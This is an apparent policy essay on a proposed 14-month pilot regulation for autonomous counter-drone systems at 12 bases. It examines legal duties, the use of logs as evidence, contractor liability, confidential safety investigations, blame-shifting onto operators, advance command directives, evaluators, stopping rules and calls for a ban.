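Even at a fixed base with good records, a pilot regulation would affect people's legal positions. Officers at some of the 12 bases would have duties that officers of the same rank elsewhere did not, and the new records could later help to convict them. Before the pilot began, the ministry would have to decide how investigators may use those records, who evaluates the pilot and what would end it early.

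### The laws of war at every base

A defence minister can add to soldiers' duties by order but cannot release them from the laws of war. Those laws bind the state, and a state cannot use its domestic rules to excuse a breach of a treaty. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect them "in all circumstances", with no exception for experiments. If checking for civilian aircraft is a feasible precaution, a ministry cannot let some bases skip it to measure the check's effect.

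The comparison bases keep every existing duty, including the duty to refer suspected war crimes for investigation. They must also benefit from what the army learns. If the pilot bases discover that a software version mistakes light aircraft for drones, the ministry has to warn all 12 bases at once. Because the warning would help the comparison bases too, comparing the two groups would understate the rule's benefit. Evaluators can record the date of each warning, but they have to accept this underestimate.

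A pilot could raise the legal standard at bases outside it, because the law requires all feasible precautions. If officers at the pilot bases show that they can check nearby flight plans in two minutes, an officer at a comparison base who skipped the check would struggle to call it impractical, unless that base lacked the staff or the data.

People who live near the bases or fly past them have not consented to the pilot regulation. Those near a comparison base face the same risk as they would without it, which is a good answer to this objection. The answer is weaker for people near the other bases, because an added duty can do harm. An officer who has to justify automatic mode might leave the system in manual mode, and a hostile drone might then reach a fuel store beside a village. The answer also fails once the ministry has good evidence that the rule saves lives, because delaying it at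 some bases for the sake of a comparison would then lead to deaths.

At a domestic base, the ministry can publish the plan, inform residents and local airfields, and ask an ethics committee from outside the armed forces to approve it, but these steps do not amount to consent. The ministry cannot take even these steps for strikes in enemy territory, so the lack of consent remains an objection there, though it is a stronger objection to using the weapon than to recording its use.

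### Different duties for different soldiers

An officer who cannot explain why automatic mode was necessary has broken an order at a pilot base, but may not have broken one at a comparison base. Armies routinely give different units different orders, and the American and French courts that tolerated experiments that treated people differently would probably see little wrong with this.

The unfairness is greater when two officers make the same mistake and only one gets caught. Suppose each leaves the wrong boundary in the settings, and each system shoots down a friendly drone. At the pilot base, investigators use the recorder's data to prove the carelessness, and the officer receives a reprimand. At the comparison base, the data stay sealed and local investigators never find the error. The first officer could fairly complain that chance determined which of them was punished.

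For minor faults that only the new records revealed, the ministry could limit the penalty to retraining or a written warning. The limit should not cover crimes or lies to investigators. It would weaken the evaluation, since officers who expect mild consequences may behave differently from officers under a permanent rule. An accused officer at a comparison base should also be able to have the sealed data opened, because the data might clear them.

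### When a logged fault becomes evidence

On a Monday, the system at one base marks a light aircraft as hostile, and the operator stops the system just in time. The commander reads the report of the near miss but on Thursday activates the system with the same settings, and it shoots down a similar aircraft, killing the two people on board. Prosecutors now have written proof that the commander knew about the fault.

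How much the log proves depends on the charge. One error in several hundred engagements shows a risk, but that is far short of the virtual certainty required under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, so the log alone would not be enough to convict anyone of a war crime. National military law often punishes negligence or recklessness as well, so the log could be decisive in a case under that law. A senior commander is liable under Article 28 only if a subordinate committed a crime. A report of a software fault would not establish one, but a commander who received a report that an operator had knowingly fired on a civilian aircraft would have a duty to act.

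Some commanders would rather not know about a system's faults. The automatic recorder makes that harder, and avoiding the reports gives an officer little protection under a law that covers what they should have known. The ministry would do better to protect commanders from punishment for reporting a fault while leaving their later decisions open to review. A commander could not be punished for disclosing a near miss on Monday, for example, but a reviewer could ask why the system was on again on Thursday. If the ministry instead promised that nobody would ever use the log against a commander, a commander could report a fault and keep the system running for a month without consequences.

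The log can also help a commander who asked headquarters to suspend the system and was refused. The pilot should therefore require a named officer above the base to decide within 24 hours whether a system with a reported fault stays in use, and to give reasons. Otherwise, people throughout the chain of command could know about the fault and each assume that someone else was dealing with it.

### What developers owe

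Besides its contractual duties to disclose test results and faults, the developer should remain liable for damage, as in most regulatory sandboxes. In the United States, though, victims who sue may face the government contractor defence.

The Supreme Court created the modern defence in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. The father of a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract had required it to open outward. The Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

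1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about the dangers that the specifications involved.

Lower courts later extended this protection to almost anything a contractor did in support of combat. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a bomb on the base and killed five people. The Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had not supervised him. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued for negligence. The Court voted six to three to let the suit continue because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. It did not decide whether Fluor owed damages.

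The majority repeated an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer still has to build it safely. A contract for a counter-drone system would resemble the air conditioner order if it required only that the system misclassify no more than one civilian aircraft in 10,000. The developer would choose how to achieve that and remain exposed to claims. The contract would be closer to the hatch if officials approved the exact score at which the software marks an object as hostile, because the developer could then argue that officials made the choice.

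The close official supervision that a pilot needs could therefore strengthen the developer's defence. The condition about warnings is useful because it rewards developers for disclosing dangers. But a developer that warns of a fault and is told not to change the software may escape liability, and the government keeps its immunity from claims arising from wartime combat. A victim could then have nobody to sue, which is a good reason to set up a compensation fund before the pilot starts.

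Fluor did not dispute that the Army had found it at fault, and that finding helped Hencely's case. Findings from a pilot could help claimants in the same way, so developers would have a reason to resist them. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their risks and prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore wider protection by statute. It also describes the dissenting judges' worry that such suits would expose secret documents and take soldiers away from their duties to testify. Those problems would be worse in a lawsuit over a weapon's target settings than in one about escorting a worker around a base.

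### Separate safety and legal investigations

An operator who admits to looking away from the screen helps the army prevent another accident but may end their career. Military aviation deals with this conflict by holding two separate investigations. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) reserves safety investigations for preventing further accidents and leaves every other purpose, including discipline and compensation, to legal investigations. The rules cover drones as well as crewed aircraft.

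If an Air Force drone crashed into a house, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. A safety board collects the wreckage, the recorder data and witness statements. If detectives open a criminal investigation, it takes precedence until they have ruled out a crime.
2. The board's president may promise confidentiality to a witness who is reluctant to talk. The president cannot offer this to everyone as a matter of course, and a witness who lies loses the protection.
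3. The board writes down its analysis, causes and recommendations. These are privileged, as are the confidential statements. The Air Force may not use them to discipline anyone or settle a claim, and does not release them under freedom of information law.
4. The board gives all the non-privileged facts to a separate accident investigation board, which interviews witnesses itself. Nobody who gave technical advice to the safety board may advise the second one.
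5. The accident board publishes a report with its president's opinion on the cause. Officers give a copy to the families of the dead and brief them on it.

Promises of confidentiality are also available after friendly fire and after accidents with guided missiles and directed-energy weapons. The system could therefore suit many autonomous weapons with little change.

In *The DoD Safety Privilege*, Vadnais and King trace the safety privilege to a 1963 ruling. Jack Machin, the only survivor of a bomber crash, wanted the safety report for a lawsuit against the maker of the propeller assemblies. The court withheld the confidential statements and the investigators' deliberations but not the factual findings of Air Force mechanics. Vadnais and King warn that without the privilege, witnesses would hold back information and "the whole enterprise falls apart". Vadnais is a lawyer at the Air Force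 Safety Center, and the article relies on court rulings and official experience without comparing what witnesses say with and without a promise of confidentiality. The argument is still plausible, particularly for faults that only the person at the controls noticed.

Confidentiality encourages witnesses to speak candidly to safety investigators, but it can also keep information from victims. Suppose an operator tells the safety board, in confidence, that the crew routinely ignored a certain warning, and then declines to talk to the accident board. The army would know why an aircraft was shot down, but the victims' families and the courts might never find out. Commanders also cannot use the safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation. A pilot regulation could avoid this last problem by requiring an accountability inquiry after every incident.

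The two inquiries should receive identical copies of the machine's record on the first day. The accountability inquiry would include the 72-hour finding and the outside review, and its investigators would tell witnesses that their answers could have consequences. Evaluators could then compare the two sets of findings. If the safety teams correctly explained 80% of incidents and the accountability investigators 60%, the gap would be a rough estimate of how much victims are not told because of confidentiality. In the American system, evaluators would need special permission to make this comparison, which the defence secretary can grant, because their purpose is not accident prevention.

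### The moral crumple zone

A pilot regulation could lead to more people being punished without improving accountability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

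In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had not classified her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

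Elish finds the same pattern in older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level and managers had ignored a recurring blockage. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, press reports focused on the crew's confusion after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the crew a specified time to take over, so any failure after that handover counts as the crew's.

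A counter-drone system that displays a warning for eight seconds before firing could pass the same kind of test. Investigators might conclude that the operator was at fault despite a working system, without asking whether anyone could have understood the warning in that time. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it results from how work is divided between person and machine, without anyone having to intend it.

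The pattern is not universal. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame, not the technicians. Elish notes that the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiry, and suggests that crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised event. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to be cautious about a 72-hour finding. The preliminary finding should establish who did what and leave fault to the outside reviewers.

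Suppose ten incidents lead to one punishment under the old rules, and ten similar incidents lead to seven punishments under the new rules, all of operators. A ministry could announce a sevenfold increase in accountability even if operator error had caused only two of the ten incidents under the new rules. In that case, at least five of the seven operators were punished for other people's decisions, and whoever approved the software may never have been questioned.

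The rule that names a commander for each activation could shift blame from the operator to a commander who had little control over the failure. The record should therefore also name the people who approved the software version and the settings, and reviewers should have the power to question all of them. Officers must also be free to refuse automatic mode without a penalty, because otherwise the record would name someone who had no real choice.

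### Recording a commander's decisions in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders record their judgement in advance for attacks in which nobody can intervene. A commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact, or acting too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

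The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would run simulations at a speed that people can follow, slowing a missile defence engagement or speeding up weeks of undersea patrol. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and specify what the system must record for later review. Senior commanders would need to understand a summary and accept ultimate responsibility.

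The directive goes further than a launch record, which shows what a commander chose but not which alternatives they considered. For a munition that seeks out rocket launchers, the directive might note that farm trucks use the same road at harvest time and forbid attacks there in September. If the munition then hit a truck in September, investigators would know that someone had foreseen the danger and could ask why it was launched. The directive could also protect commanders from unfair blame. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information was not free enough to be morally responsible. A list of what the commander was shown would help investigators find whoever left something out.

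Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways nobody planned for. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind, but its surroundings can change, and an update can change its software. Another weakness is that the proposal leaves the specific legal requirements to each state.

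The medical comparison is also limited because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts risks for strangers. A directive that is too broad, such as one authorising attacks on "military vehicles" anywhere in a district, would mostly protect the commander from legal blame. Once an army has old directives on file, staff may also copy the last one without thinking.

An inexpensive way for a ministry to test a directive for vagueness would be to give it to two officers who had not helped write it and ask them separately whether it allows each of 20 imagined attacks. If they often disagreed, the directive would be too vague to hold anyone to. Each directive should also expire after a few days, or sooner if the software or the situation on the ground changes. With those limits, directives are a promising addition for weapons beyond communication range, but the pilot at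 fixed bases would provide little evidence of how well they work for such weapons.

### Choosing the evaluator

The reviewers who judge individual incidents should not also evaluate the pilot, because their work is part of what it tests. The ministry has four plausible candidates for the evaluator role.

| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Knows the ministry well, but officials can obstruct it, as the Pentagon's did over the civilian harm reforms | Works inside the ministry | Can publish reports with secrets removed |
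| National audit office | Usually has a legal right to records, but fewer military specialists | Usually reports to the legislature | Can publish, although some findings may stay classified |
| Parliamentary committee | Can question officials in private, but has few staff to analyse data | Outside the ministry, with party loyalties | Can publish non-secret findings |
| Outside body, such as a university | Only what a law or contract grants | High if the ministry cannot cut its funding | Free to publish unless the contract gives the ministry a veto |

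The audit office is probably the best lead evaluator, with university statisticians under contract to analyse the data. It can't make a ministry accept its advice, as the US Government Accountability Office found when the Pentagon refused to set goals for reducing civilian harm. The order creating the pilot should therefore set the goals and give the auditors access to the sealed recordings and the outside reviews. The inspector general could pursue any wrongdoing the auditors found, and a parliamentary committee could receive the classified version of their report.

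The auditors should not need the minister's approval to publish. They could publish the analysis plan before the first base adopts the rule, then release the main results on a fixed date. The ministry could ask them to remove details such as a radar's range or a base's weak spots, but not the number of wrong accusations. Managed access, which protected secrets during chemical weapons inspections, could settle many disputes about what the auditors may see.

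### Stopping rules

A ministry under pressure will find reasons to continue, so the plan should say in advance what would interrupt the pilot. It also needs to separate stopping the weapon from stopping the rule, since either could be the source of the danger. For the 12 bases, the plan might say:

1. If a system kills or injures a civilian or a friendly soldier, automatic mode stops at that base until the outside reviewers have identified the cause or agreed on a safeguard.
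2. If two incidents share a software fault, every base stops using that version.
3. If a base has three near misses in a month, the reviewers examine it within a week.
4. If the new duties themselves cause harm, for example because an officer was filling in a form during an attack, the ministry suspends the duty responsible.
5. If a base alters records or denies the evaluators access, they report it to parliament immediately and the base loses automatic mode.

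The third rule triggers an examination rather than a shutdown because near misses cluster by chance. If each base averages one near miss a month, about 8% of bases, or roughly one of the 12, will have three or more in any given month.

Good results can also justify ending the comparison early and applying the rule at every base, but evaluators should not keep testing until they get a positive result. If they tested at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first positive result, a rule with no effect would appear to work about 14% of the time. One planned check halfway through, with a much stricter threshold, would be safer.

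In a war, rules that require an army to suspend a weapon after an accident and investigate near misses would burden only one side, because the enemy would not follow them. An army could reply that the laws of war already bind it whatever the enemy does, and that a weapon that shoots down the army's own drones is a military problem too. Most of the record-keeping is also automatic, which reduces the burden. For wartime, the plan could let a senior commander keep automatic mode on during an attack for 24 hours at a time, if the commander gives written reasons and the evaluators learn of it the same day.

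That answers most of the objection at a fixed base, but less of it at the front. Transmitting a record can reveal a unit's position, and a unit under fire may have nobody free to investigate. Uploads could wait until the unit is safe, but the rule would still sometimes put the army at a disadvantage to the enemy, and a government should admit this when it asks soldiers to comply.

### When the term ends

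After month 14, the duties should by default stay in force at the 12 bases only, until the auditors have published their results and the minister has announced a decision with reasons. If the duties lapsed automatically, a ministry that disliked them could wait for them to expire. Extending them automatically to the whole army would repeat the mistake that France's Council of State criticised, of extending measures before their evaluation was finished. A ministry could still delay its decision, but the results would be public and the bases would go on keeping records.

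The army should preserve those records whatever the minister decides, because the International Criminal Court has no time limit for prosecuting war crimes and a victim's family may take years to learn which system shot down an aircraft.

### The case for a ban

None of these safeguards addresses the objection that some autonomous weapons should not exist. According to The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called in August for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again urged a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. To people who hold this view, a pilot makes a practice that should be banned look orderly, because a ministry could cite its named commanders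 and 72-hour findings as proof that it uses these weapons responsibly.

Devitt, who now publishes as Kate Conroy, disputes part of this view. At an ICRC conference, Conroy argued in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war better than people do if governments invested in making them do so, but doubted that governments would. Conroy also argued that some of the most shocking harm to civilians involving AI came from systems that did exactly what people had asked. This is a good argument for holding people to account, but it does not answer the moral objection, because a person can take full responsibility for letting a machine select human targets and still be wrong to do it.

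A pilot can avoid most of the problem by covering counter-drone systems at fixed bases. These systems target objects, operators watch them, and armies already use them, so testing a stricter rule on them does not introduce a new way of killing. The records might even help the ICRC's case, since frequent unexpected behaviour would be evidence that a weapon is too unpredictable to use. But if a ministry extended the pilot to munitions that target people, the problem would remain in full, because counting complete findings cannot show that such a weapon is acceptable. The order creating the pilot should exclude those weapons.

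The risk that a pilot will delay a treaty is more immediate. The ICRC (2026) published a working paper in August on what binding rules should contain, so negotiators can start without a pilot. Governments that prefer no treaty could still ask everyone to wait for the pilot's results.

A pilot and treaty negotiations can run at the same time, as the chemical weapons trials and negotiations did. A 14-month pilot that began in January 2027 would end in February 2028, while the UN experts were still drafting. A government could also commit in advance to negotiating regardless of what the pilot found. That would answer the objection about delay for a state that wants a treaty and needs to know which duties are workable. A state that opposes a treaty could still use an unfinished pilot as an excuse to delay. In any case, the ban on weapons that target people should not wait for evidence about record-keeping.
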